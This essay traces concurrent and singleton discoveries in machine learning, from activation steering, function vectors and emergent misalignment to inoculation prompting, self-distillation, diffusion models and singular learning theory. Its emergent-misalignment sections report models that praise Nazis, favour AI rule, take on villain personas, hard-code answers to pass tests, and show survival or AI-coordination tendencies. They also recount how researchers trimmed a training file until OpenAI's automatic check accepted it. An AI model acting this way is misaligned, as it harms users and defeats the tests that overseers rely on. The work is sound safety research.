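In their preprint, Turner and colleagues write that Li's group developed a similar method independently. Turner's group had published first and had nothing to gain from saying so. Each group also reached the idea through its own earlier work. Turner and others had been steering a small network that solved mazes to reach a piece of cheese. They made a "cheese vector" by comparing the network's activations with and without the cheese, and subtracting this vector made the network ignore the cheese. Kenneth Li, the Harvard paper's first author, had studied a network trained on the board game Othello and changed its moves by editing its internal representation of the board.

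Both groups, however, thank the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Chris Olah for feedback or discussions, so an idea could have passed between the groups in conversation. The Harvard paper also cites Turner's post as previous work. That citation may have been added in a revision, because the same text links to a model based on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Even if the citation was there in June, the Harvard group had probably started before the post appeared, because testing three models, comparing four directions (including a random one) and having people check a sample of the answers would have been a lot of work for one month.

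The two methods were probably concurrent discoveries of the same operation, but their practical uses only partly overlapped. Someone who wanted more truthful answers and had a few hundred labelled examples could have used either. Turner's version would have been much easier for trying out a vector for weddings or anger, because it needs only two prompts and no labels.

### What "first" means for a recombined method

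Turner's group credited Subramani and others with being the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its residual stream. It claimed only to be the first to do so without using machine optimization, such as gradient descent, to find the vectors.

The claim depends on all of its qualifications. If it were not limited to language models, White's smile vector would predate it by seven years, and the earlier maze experiments of Turner and others would count too. If it included methods that use optimization, Subramani's group would have been first. The combination seems to have been new, or nearly so. The closest rival is work by Merullo and others, which Turner's group described as parallel. Merullo's group took a vector that one layer computed while the model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it in an unrelated context, where it turned "China" into "Beijing". This method also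 added a vector from one run to another, but its purpose was to explain how the model recalls facts.

Turner and colleagues use "without optimization" to mean without gradient descent. They still choose the layer and the coefficient by trying many combinations and keeping the best, which is optimization in the everyday sense.

Li's method is hard to classify in this scheme because it uses training to choose the heads but not to compute the vector. In its review of earlier work, the preprint groups Li's method with its own as computing the vector directly, but adds that Li's group did this "not without some prior optimization". In the introduction, the preprint lists Li among past work that needed labelled data or backward passes. Both descriptions are defensible, but only the second supports a sharp contrast between Activation Addition and all earlier work.

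The preprint's original subtitle was *Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. By October 2024 the title had become *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, according to the reference list of *Angular Steering* (2025). The new title emphasizes the name Turner's group had coined for the field and omits the claim to have avoided optimization. There is no public explanation for the change, so it isn't evidence that the group gave up the claim.

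The December paper is a simpler case of the same problem. Its vector is the average activation with a behaviour minus the average without it, which is White's formula from 2016 applied to a different kind of network. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that Li's group extracted its directions in the same way. Their new contributions were the tests and the combination of Li's averages with Turner's choice of where to add the vector.

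It also shares a weakness with the smile vector. Activations at the answer letter differ between "A" and "B" regardless of the question. If the answer showing the behaviour were always "A", the vector would partly represent the letter, just as White's unbalanced vector partly represented gender.

### Function vectors and task vectors

In October 2023, two other groups found vectors that make a model perform a task. They were studying in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For example, a good model continues "hot → cold, big → small, up →" with "down" without being told to produce opposites.

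Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), at Tel Aviv University and Google, argued in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a language model compresses the examples in its prompt into a single vector, and that its answer then depends only on this vector and the new input. Todd, Millicent Li and colleagues (2023), at Northeastern University, reached much the same conclusion in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

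Todd's group averaged the activations at the last token over many prompts with examples of opposites. It then gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a single word without any examples and added the average at layer 12. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

To find a stronger vector, the group looked for the attention heads that carried the task.

1. It recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples.
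2. It shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task.
3. It ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with the recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. It chose the ten heads with the largest average effect and added up their recorded outputs. The sum is the function vector.

The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, such as finding opposites, naming capitals and translating words into French.

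| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| With the averaged activations | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| With the function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The function vector raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy without examples from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only inputs that the model gets right when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores.

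The October papers report the same main finding, and either would have been enough for someone who wanted to know whether a model represents a task as a vector. Their methods differ much as Turner's and Li's do. Task vectors come from the residual stream at one position, while function vectors come from selected attention heads. The averaged activations in the table resemble a task vector, but they aren't a fair test of Hendel's method, because Todd's group used them only as a starting point.

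Later researchers generally treat the discovery as concurrent, but they differ on which paper they treat as the main one. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies task vectors and calls function vectors concurrent, while *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) does the reverse. Both also call the in-context vectors of Liu and others concurrent, whereas Turner and colleagues describe them as similar work that followed their own. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) goes further and says that Hendel's and Todd's groups made the discovery independently. These are outside judgements, but the two groups' papers appeared in the same month and each reports experiments on several models and many tasks, so neither group is likely to have copied the other.

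### Did the versions work equally well?

The effects reported in 2023 can't show which version of activation steering was best. On TruthfulQA, for example, Zou's group reported a gain of 18.1 points in accuracy, while Li's group at Harvard gained at most 5.6 points on the multiple-choice part of the test. But the two groups steered different models, and some models have more room to improve than others.

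Panickssery and colleagues compared steering to using a system prompt, a written instruction on how the model should behave. The scores below are the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
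| Accepting changes to itself | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering alone did better than the system prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and combining the two was best on five. But steering towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) slightly reduced it in this test. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method consistently steers every behaviour on multiple-choice questions. Stronger steering was not an easy fix, because large coefficients made the model's writing worse.

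Another limitation comes from adding the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. If a model's tendency to refuse measures 0 on one request and 3 on another, adding 2 gives 2 and 5, so the same setting produces different behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major weakness of Contrastive Activation Addition.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a group centred on Stanford, compared many of the methods under the same conditions. The task was to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. The tests used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and fluency.

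The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a low mark on any one of them lowers it sharply. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while marks of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. This matters for steering because a vector strong enough to make the model mention the bridge every time may also make the text incoherent.

Prompting was the best method for making a model produce a concept, followed by fine-tuning. The difference between averages, which the Harvard group and Panickssery's group had both used, did better than sparse autoencoders but much worse than prompting or fine-tuning. It was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that is good for recognising a concept is therefore not necessarily good for producing it, as Li's group had already found with its probes.

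The only steering method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning was a new one that Wu and colleagues introduced. It uses gradient descent to train a vector to detect and produce the concept at the same time. Turner's group had been pleased to avoid optimization, but in this comparison it helped when the vector was trained for both tasks. A steering vector trained only to produce the concept was not competitive.

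*AxBench* is not an exact test of the 2023 methods. The pairs of prompts in Contrastive Activation Addition differ by a single letter, which removes most irrelevant differences. Wu and colleagues instead averaged over 72 texts with a concept and 72 without it, often written in response to different requests. Most of their concepts were topics rather than behaviours such as refusal. They also compared steering with prompting but did not test the combination, which had given the best results on most of Panickssery's tests.

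The way Wu and colleagues chose the features may also partly explain why sparse autoencoders did badly. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters. But this procedure gives up part of the main attraction of sparse autoencoders, which was that they find useful directions without labelled data.

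## Fine-tuning findings and methods, 2025 to 2026

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the non-profit Truthful AI, and others reported an extreme case, which they named emergent misalignment. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to praise Nazis and say that AI should rule the world. They found this by accident, and there is no sign that anyone else had found the full effect. Follow-up work overlapped much more. By the end of July, three teams had linked such changes to directions in a model's activations, and on a single day in October two teams published the same method for preventing them.

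### The insecure code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that after this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code.

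Betley's model gave malicious advice to people who had asked harmless questions, though it still refused to give a recipe for napalm. This failure was different from the weakened refusals that researchers already knew fine-tuning could cause.

Betley described the discovery in an online post, *finding emergent misalignment*. His team had been studying whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. For example, a model trained on risky bets described its approach to decisions as "bold". They had tried the same with insecure code, but OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file and they shelved the experiment. After submitting their paper in October 2024, they decided to strengthen it with more experiments, and Betley went back to this one. He removed the most suspicious-looking examples until the check accepted the rest.

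The plan was to ask the model about its code. Betley also asked it to rate its alignment with human values, though he later could not say why he had asked. It rated itself much lower than the original model did. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested a question about napalm. When that failed, they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts they got a clearly misaligned answer.

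Betley thought they had been very lucky. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000 the effect was very weak, so they might have missed it with a slightly stricter check. The final wording of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asks it ten times has a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

Nobody seems to have predicted the result either. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that implied it. His team had also run a small survey without revealing the result, and respondents did not expect it.

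The closest independent finding came from the University of Stuttgart earlier the same month. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) reported that models fine-tuned on misleading trivia also produced more toxic text. Betley's team probably had its own result by then, so the two findings look independent, but they are only partial duplicates. Other researchers could have learned from the Stuttgart result that bad training data could have effects beyond its subject, but not how extreme those effects could be. The result is some evidence that someone would eventually have found the larger effect without Betley's team.

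### Three routes to a persona

Once the finding was public, the obvious next questions were which kinds of data caused the effect and what changed inside the model. Other researchers could reuse Betley's test questions, and steering vectors and sparse autoencoders were already standard tools.

In June, researchers at Imperial College London reported that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even extreme-sports advice also caused emergent misalignment. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the Imperial researchers produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix only by the outer product of two vectors, so for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix it trains 2,000 numbers instead of a million. If such a small change is enough, the model may be learning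 something simple, perhaps a shift along one direction.

The same month, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) described a four-step search for such directions in GPT-4o.

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Theirs had 2.1 million features.
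2. Keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose the most.
3. Steer the original model with each one, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.
4. Subtract these from the fine-tuned models to check that misalignment falls, and read the texts on which they are most active to see what they represent.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several other features represented sarcasm. The team suggested that a model learns many personas from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas most likely to give them.

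A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model can imitate two characters, an assistant and a villain, and initially gives the assistant a weight of 99% and the villain 1%. The assistant writes insecure code without being asked 5% of the time, and the villain does so 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure example raises the villain's weight to 14%, a second raises it to 72% and a third to 98%. The model would then answer like the villain on every subject. Gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule directly, but it also shifts the model towards whatever makes the training examples more likely.

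Wang's group found support for this account in reinforcement learning. When they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number, so the model could not have copied malice from someone else's text. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

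Soligo and others, from the Imperial group, found a direction for misalignment without using an autoencoder. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers, much as Panickssery's group had done for refusal and sycophancy. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations made it misaligned. Removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned, so the models had converged on much the same representation of misalignment.

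Anthropic's persona vectors followed in July, in a paper by Chen, Arditi and others. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a written description of a character trait. It then computes the vector automatically, again as a difference between averages. Developers can use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait.

| | Wang and colleagues | Soligo and others | Chen and others |
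|---|---|---|---|
| First public | June 2025 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Starting point | A model before and after harmful fine-tuning | A misaligned model's good and bad answers | A description of a trait |
| How they found the direction | Autoencoder features that became more active | Difference between averages | Difference between averages |
| Result | Ten features, including the toxic persona | A general direction, and others for particular kinds of misalignment | One direction for each trait |

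The two June results were probably concurrent discoveries. Wang's group at OpenAI called Soligo's paper concurrent, and the teams used different methods on different models. Either method would have worked for turning misalignment up or down. OpenAI's method also gave clues about what the direction represents, but it required a large autoencoder.

The persona vectors paper is less independent. Evans, one of its authors, had also worked on the original finding. Wang and colleagues thanked him and his co-author Jack Lindsey for feedback, so at least these two had probably seen OpenAI's results before publishing their own. But the Anthropic paper's method also follows from earlier work on steering, and the paper covers traits in general.

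Soligo's group did not use an autoencoder, so its result is a useful check on OpenAI's. Both found that a few directions can control the behaviour, which makes it unlikely that the autoencoder created the pattern. The results don't show that the model literally adopts a character. That interpretation rests mainly on the texts that activate OpenAI's features.

Two papers from the summer of 2026 examined where the personas come from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant directions before training any misaligned model, to test whether they cause misalignment or only describe it. A month later, in August, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the autoencoder search on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They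 then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Both papers support the view that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model, but their methods are too different for either to replace the other.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting is a way to keep a model from picking up a trait that its training data contains. A developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction to show the trait, then leaves the instruction out when using the finished model. Two papers introduced the method in October 2025, both with titles that begin *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did their research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

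In a simple demonstration, Tan's group fine-tuned a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals, even on other subjects. The researchers next trained a new model with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. Tested without that instruction, it replied in English, though still often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead had the reverse effect.

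Both groups think the instruction works because it makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less to change. In next-token prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's pre-softmax score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01, the gradient is −0.99, which pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the gradient is only −0.1. The capitals are still surprising, so the model still learns them.

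The same idea applies to the example of the assistant and the villain. If the prompt asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant will write it too. If both characters write it 80% of the time, the examples are no longer evidence for the villain, and the villain's weight stays at 1%.

Tan's group tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The instruction removed nearly all of the broad misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code. One dataset contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A placebo instruction, worded much like one that worked but without mentioning flawed code, did not help.

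Wichers's group concentrated on whether a model could still learn useful skills. In one experiment, they trained a model on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. They added instructions that asked for this cheating, such as a request for code that would pass the visible test and fail on anything else. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned programming syntax and how to follow instructions without picking up the cheating. They also reduced flattery, toxic language and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

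The researchers tested the explanation by measuring how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training. Instructions that brought it out more strongly generally protected better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they still protected it. The researchers attributed this to the model's poor ability to follow instructions, but the result fits the explanation poorly, because an instruction with no effect on the model should not reduce what training has to change.

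The papers also report conflicting results on mixed data. When only half of Tan's examples were bad, a general instruction to be malicious did little, and the instruction worked only if it described when the bad behaviour occurred. Wichers's group got good results using the same instruction for an even mix of cheating and correct solutions. The two groups discussed the conflict online and agreed that it needed more experiments. If only one paper had been published, other researchers might have assumed that its result applied generally.

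### One name and one release date

The teams explained the overlap in a joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*. They discovered they were studying the same technique only when it was too late for a merger to make sense, so they agreed to use one name and release their papers on the same day. Tan's group had proposed the name, and Wichers and colleagues credited the group for it again in their own summary on 16 October.

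Because the two teams coordinated their releases, the dates don't show which had the result first. But the announcement is better evidence of independence than most groups leave, because it was written at the time and both teams stood behind it. Coordination also spared readers from having two names for one method, as they do with Concrete and Gumbel-softmax. Teams can coordinate only if they find out about each other before publishing and trust each other enough to wait. These teams had contacts in common, such as Samuel Marks, one of Wichers's co-authors, whom Tan's group thanked for feedback.

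The two October papers also had precursors in common. In Betley's original paper, which Tan had helped write, the same insecure code caused no broad misalignment when it was requested for teaching. Chen and others had also described preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. According to Tan and colleagues, Chen's group had also tried a version that used prompts. The two papers are therefore a concurrent discovery of a general method, parts of which were already public.

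A third version, recontextualization, appeared the same month. Azarbal and others applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own training examples. The model answers under one prompt, and training treats the answer as a response to another, such as one that asks for the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues reported that this reduced specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose. Both inoculation papers call the work concurrent, but Azarbal, Gillioz and Wichers co-wrote both the recontextualization paper and one of the inoculation papers, so recontextualization adds little evidence that a separate group would have had the idea.

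Inoculation gives incomplete protection. Tan's group found that some system prompts could still bring out the misalignment, including one that only described the model as writing code. In April 2026, *Conditional misalignment* confirmed that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 misbehaved under several system prompts, some of them harmless. Inoculation may partly move the bad behaviour to particular contexts, where ordinary tests can miss it. Wichers's group found that two of its six models became more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

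### On-policy self-distillation

A cluster in early 2026 concerned a more general training method. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher, usually a larger model. In on-policy self-distillation, both are the same model, but the teacher also sees extra information, such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for each token in that answer. ("On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself.)

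*VASPO* (2026) writes the loss for an answer of T tokens as

loss = (1/T) Σₜ D(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

Here pₜ is the student's probability distribution for the next token, qₜ is the teacher's, and D measures how far apart they are. Training treats the teacher's distribution as fixed and adjusts only the student's.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while the teacher, which has the solution, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, one choice for D, is then about 1.15. At another position both might give 0.99 and 0.01, so the divergence is 0. Training therefore concentrates on the places where access to the solution changes the prediction. Reinforcement learning of the kind used for R1 gives the whole answer one score, which doesn't identify which token was wrong.

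*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, released in February 2026, lists three other papers, by Shenfeld, Zhao, Hübotter and their co-authors, as concurrent work with the same objective. All four papers date from 2026, so if the February version included that note, they appeared within two months of each other. The February group took the name "self-distillation" from the other three, but the four groups did not release their papers jointly. Later papers generally credit Zhao's and Hübotter's groups, and sometimes only Zhao's. The evidence for independence is weaker than for inoculation prompting because it comes from one group's description of the others.

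Several groups probably developed this method at about the same time because its main ideas already existed and its advantages were useful to anyone training reasoning models in 2025. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, traces the idea of a better-informed teacher back to 2009. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that used separate teachers to correct text written by a student. The remaining step was to use one model as both teacher and student. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to detailed feedback on every token, a teacher that requires no second model, and practice on the student's own mistakes.

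Later work found a weakness in all versions, which is that the teacher's predictions depend on information the student will not have in use. Kaur and others found that this can make reasoning models worse by suppressing self-checking and self-correction. This is probably because a teacher with the solution in its prompt gives little probability to phrases such as "let me check", so the student learns to leave them out even when it needs them. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that the same information can help models trained only to follow instructions, and attributes the harm to the kind of information rather than to self-distillation itself.

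## Contributions with no known duplicate

Only Betley's team is known to have found the full effect of emergent misalignment, so it may be a singleton. This is hard to establish for any result that attracts attention, because other researchers learn of it before they can find it independently. The record then lists one discoverer, whether the next was two months or twenty years behind.

Duplicates also go unnoticed when they exist only as unpublished drafts. In an online discussion of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, one participant suggested the "grabby aliens" model, which Robin Hanson and others submitted for publication in 2021. It estimates how common expanding alien civilisations are. Another participant replied with a rough draft on the same question from 2016, abandoned because the result had not seemed significant and nobody had shown interest.

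Other suggestions turned out to be multiple discoveries. Someone posted a list of candidates generated by language models, after removing several that were already known to be multiples, and readers soon found more. For example, two researchers at Bell Labs detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe while a group at Princeton was building equipment to look for it.

### Tests for a singleton

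A long period of neglect is one sign of a singleton. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but few people noticed until several scientists reached them again in 1900. Most potential rivals had never heard of his work, so it could not have stopped them from looking for the same laws. Nobody repeated it for 34 years, which is good evidence that he was far ahead of his contemporaries.

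But biologists took up Mendel's laws only after others rediscovered them, so genetics would probably have started at about the same time without him. The evidence that he had no close rival is also evidence that he made little difference. This objection would not apply to a lost result that people could use as soon as they found it. The example in the discussion was imaginary, a proof by Fermat of his last theorem found in an attic in 1950.

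Rivals can also testify that they were not close, which is most useful in a small field where everyone knows who is working on what. The participant who proposed this test also had doubts about it, since rivals may be gracious and cannot know what their own students would have found a year later. Rivals also can speak only for their own field. Widrow's group really was stuck on training two layers, but control theorists had already published the essential method.

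A third test is whether lack of money was the bottleneck. If a subject has made little progress for decades and a new, well-funded institute then produces major advances, the money probably made the difference. The founder might have chosen the subject because it was about to succeed anyway, but few people could predict that so accurately.

One possible test of a contribution is how long rivals take to match it when its method is kept secret, because they cannot copy the method but still have a reason to look for it. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms in the seventeenth century, kept his way of making lenses secret, and other lensmakers took decades to match his microscopes. OpenAI's o1 fails this test, since DeepSeek previewed a comparable model ten weeks later.

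The other example is Edward Lorenz, who came across deterministic chaos in 1961 while running computer simulations. Computers were spreading quickly, so many more people would soon have been doing similar calculations. If Lorenz had been decades ahead, it would be a strange coincidence that he made the discovery so early in the history of computing. This argument counts against many candidates in machine learning, where experiments often become affordable only a few years before someone publishes them.

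A short delay can still matter. If important discoveries have to come in sequence, making one a year earlier brings all the later ones forward by a year.

### Diffusion models

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced diffusion models, which generate data by learning to reverse its gradual destruction. They are the basis of image generators such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, took the idea from the physics of processes such as ink spreading through water.

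Suppose a pixel has the value 2. Each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds random noise with a variance of 0.19. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the original value remains, so the 2 has shrunk to about 0.01 and the rest is noise with a variance of almost 1. Every image ends up as the same kind of static, which is easy to sample from. (Practical models use smaller steps and more of them.)

A network then learns to undo one step at a time. If the steps are small enough, each reverse step has the same mathematical form as a forward one, a result that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took from a 1949 paper by William Feller. So the network only has to learn the mean and spread of a bell curve for each step. To generate an image, a program starts from static and applies all the learned steps.

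The method attracted little interest at first. Generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, gave better pictures and were much faster. "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting," Sohl-Dickstein said in Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023). At least some specialists had read the paper and liked it, though. Huszar (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes*, called it one of his favourites so far at that year's ICML.

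In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser Stefano Ermon developed a closely related method using a different approach. They trained a network to estimate the score, the gradient of the log probability of the data, which gives the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. A program can generate an image by repeatedly moving a little in that direction and adding a little noise, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics.

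Song had first tried this without adding noise to the training data, and it failed even on handwritten digits. He got good images after training on data with several levels of noise, using a better network design, and sampling from the highest noise level down to the lowest.

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) connected the two methods. To see why they match, suppose the clean value is 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

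1. A noise draw of 0.8 gives a noisy value of 3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.4.
2. A diffusion model in Ho's style learns to predict the draw, 0.8.
3. A score-based model learns to predict the clean value minus the noisy one, divided by the variance: (3 − 3.4) / 0.25 = −1.6.
4. Dividing −0.8 by the standard deviation also gives −1.6, so either prediction can be converted into the other.

| | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2015 | Song and Ermon, 2019 | Ho and colleagues, 2020 |
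|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Variational bound | Score matching | Weighted variational bound, equivalent to score matching |
| Generating an image | Learned reverse steps | Langevin dynamics with decreasing noise | Learned reverse steps |
| Knew the 2015 work | | No | Yes |

Jonathan Ho and colleagues reported the best FID score to date, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Ho redesigned Sohl-Dickstein's model using some of Song's ideas, so the work was not an independent discovery, although he had never met either of them.

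Song's work, however, appears to have been independent. "I was not aware of diffusion models at all," he told Quanta Magazine, and he learned of the connection from an email that Sohl-Dickstein sent him after the 2019 paper came out. He gave the same account in a later essay with the same title as the paper. These are his own recollections from some time afterwards, but his starting point supports them. He had been trying to make score matching practical for another kind of model, and his successive fixes can be explained without the 2015 paper.

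At the time, the 2015 and 2019 methods looked only superficially alike, because they had different training objectives and generated images differently. Song came to regard them as two perspectives on one family of models, and compared them to the two equivalent formulations of quantum mechanics. By that standard, the 2019 work is a rediscovery made about four years later, and the 2015 paper has a known duplicate.

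Researchers could also have arrived at diffusion models by other routes. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used a training objective similar to that of the variational autoencoder and borrowed a form of the reparameterization trick from Kingma and Welling. In *Diffusion models*, Wojtowytsch (2026) dates the theoretical foundations to the 1980s. Song also lists several earlier methods that used multiple noise levels. One of them, variational walkback (2017), shares an author with the 2015 paper, so it adds little evidence of independent discovery.

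Without the 2015 paper, good image generators of this kind might have arrived a year or two later, or with almost no delay, but this is a guess. The evidence for the rediscovery is strong. Song's 2019 model already outscored the best adversarial networks on one measure, though it was very slow. But Ho started from Sohl-Dickstein's version, so the 2015 paper had more direct influence than Mendel's did.

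### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a better candidate. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing it in the late 1990s and set it out in books published in 2009 and 2018. It concerns statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. For example, if the weight out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights into that unit can take any value without changing the output.

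The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the minimum. For small ε, the volume of settings with loss within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

Consider two models, each with parameters a and b between −1 and 1.

1. In the first model, the excess loss is a² + b². The settings within 0.01 of the minimum form a disc of radius 0.1, with an area of about 0.031. Within 0.0001 of the minimum, the area is about 0.00031. A limit 100 times stricter leaves 100 times less area, so λ = 1.
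2. In the second model, b has no effect and the excess loss is a². The acceptable settings form a strip, with an area of 0.4 at the first limit and 0.04 at the second. The area shrinks only tenfold, so λ = ½.

In an ordinary model such as the first, λ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model it can be much smaller. Bayesian learning averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how plausible the data makes them. Watanabe proved that λ also determines how well this method does on new examples. After n training examples, the average excess error is about λ/n. For 1,000 examples that is 0.001 for the first model and 0.0005 for the second, although both have two parameters. The older Bayesian information criterion, from 1978, would penalise both models equally for complexity.

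Participants in the online discussion disagreed about how much this explains. One critic asked whether it was just another way of talking about the breadth of a minimum. A defender replied that Newton's law of gravitation is, in the same sense, just another way of talking about things falling down. The value lies in having an exact theory, which also shows where simpler methods go wrong. For example, one common shortcut estimates breadth from the curvature of the loss at its minimum, but it fails in the second model because the curvature along b is zero.

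Another participant accepted the mathematics but thought people were claiming too much for it. In their view, the theory mainly corrects a counting mistake. A uniform prior over parameter settings seems to give each hypothesis almost no probability, but many settings can express the same hypothesis, and their probabilities add up. This explains why a large network need not generalise badly, but not why the functions expressed by the most settings should suit language or photographs.

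The defender answered that the learning coefficient hardly depends on the choice of prior, and that the abrupt changes the theory predicts during learning matter more. The defender later moved somewhat closer to the critic's view but still held that the theory is important.

No independent derivation of Watanabe's main results is known, even though few machine-learning researchers outside a small circle used them until about 2020. The mathematics of how volumes shrink near singularities was available by the 1970s. The nearest rival was probably Shun-ichi Amari's group, also in Japan, which studied the same singularities at about the same time. It used a different kind of geometry and paid more attention to how singularities slow down training.

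Watanabe's theory was almost ignored for two decades, which suggests that nobody else was close to deriving it, and without him it might well have arrived ten or more years later. But the Mendel objection applies here too. Interest grew once deep learning made it urgent to understand models with more parameters than examples, and that urgency might have led someone else to derive the theory. There is fairly good reason to call it a singleton, but much less to think that current practice would be different without it.

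### Grokking

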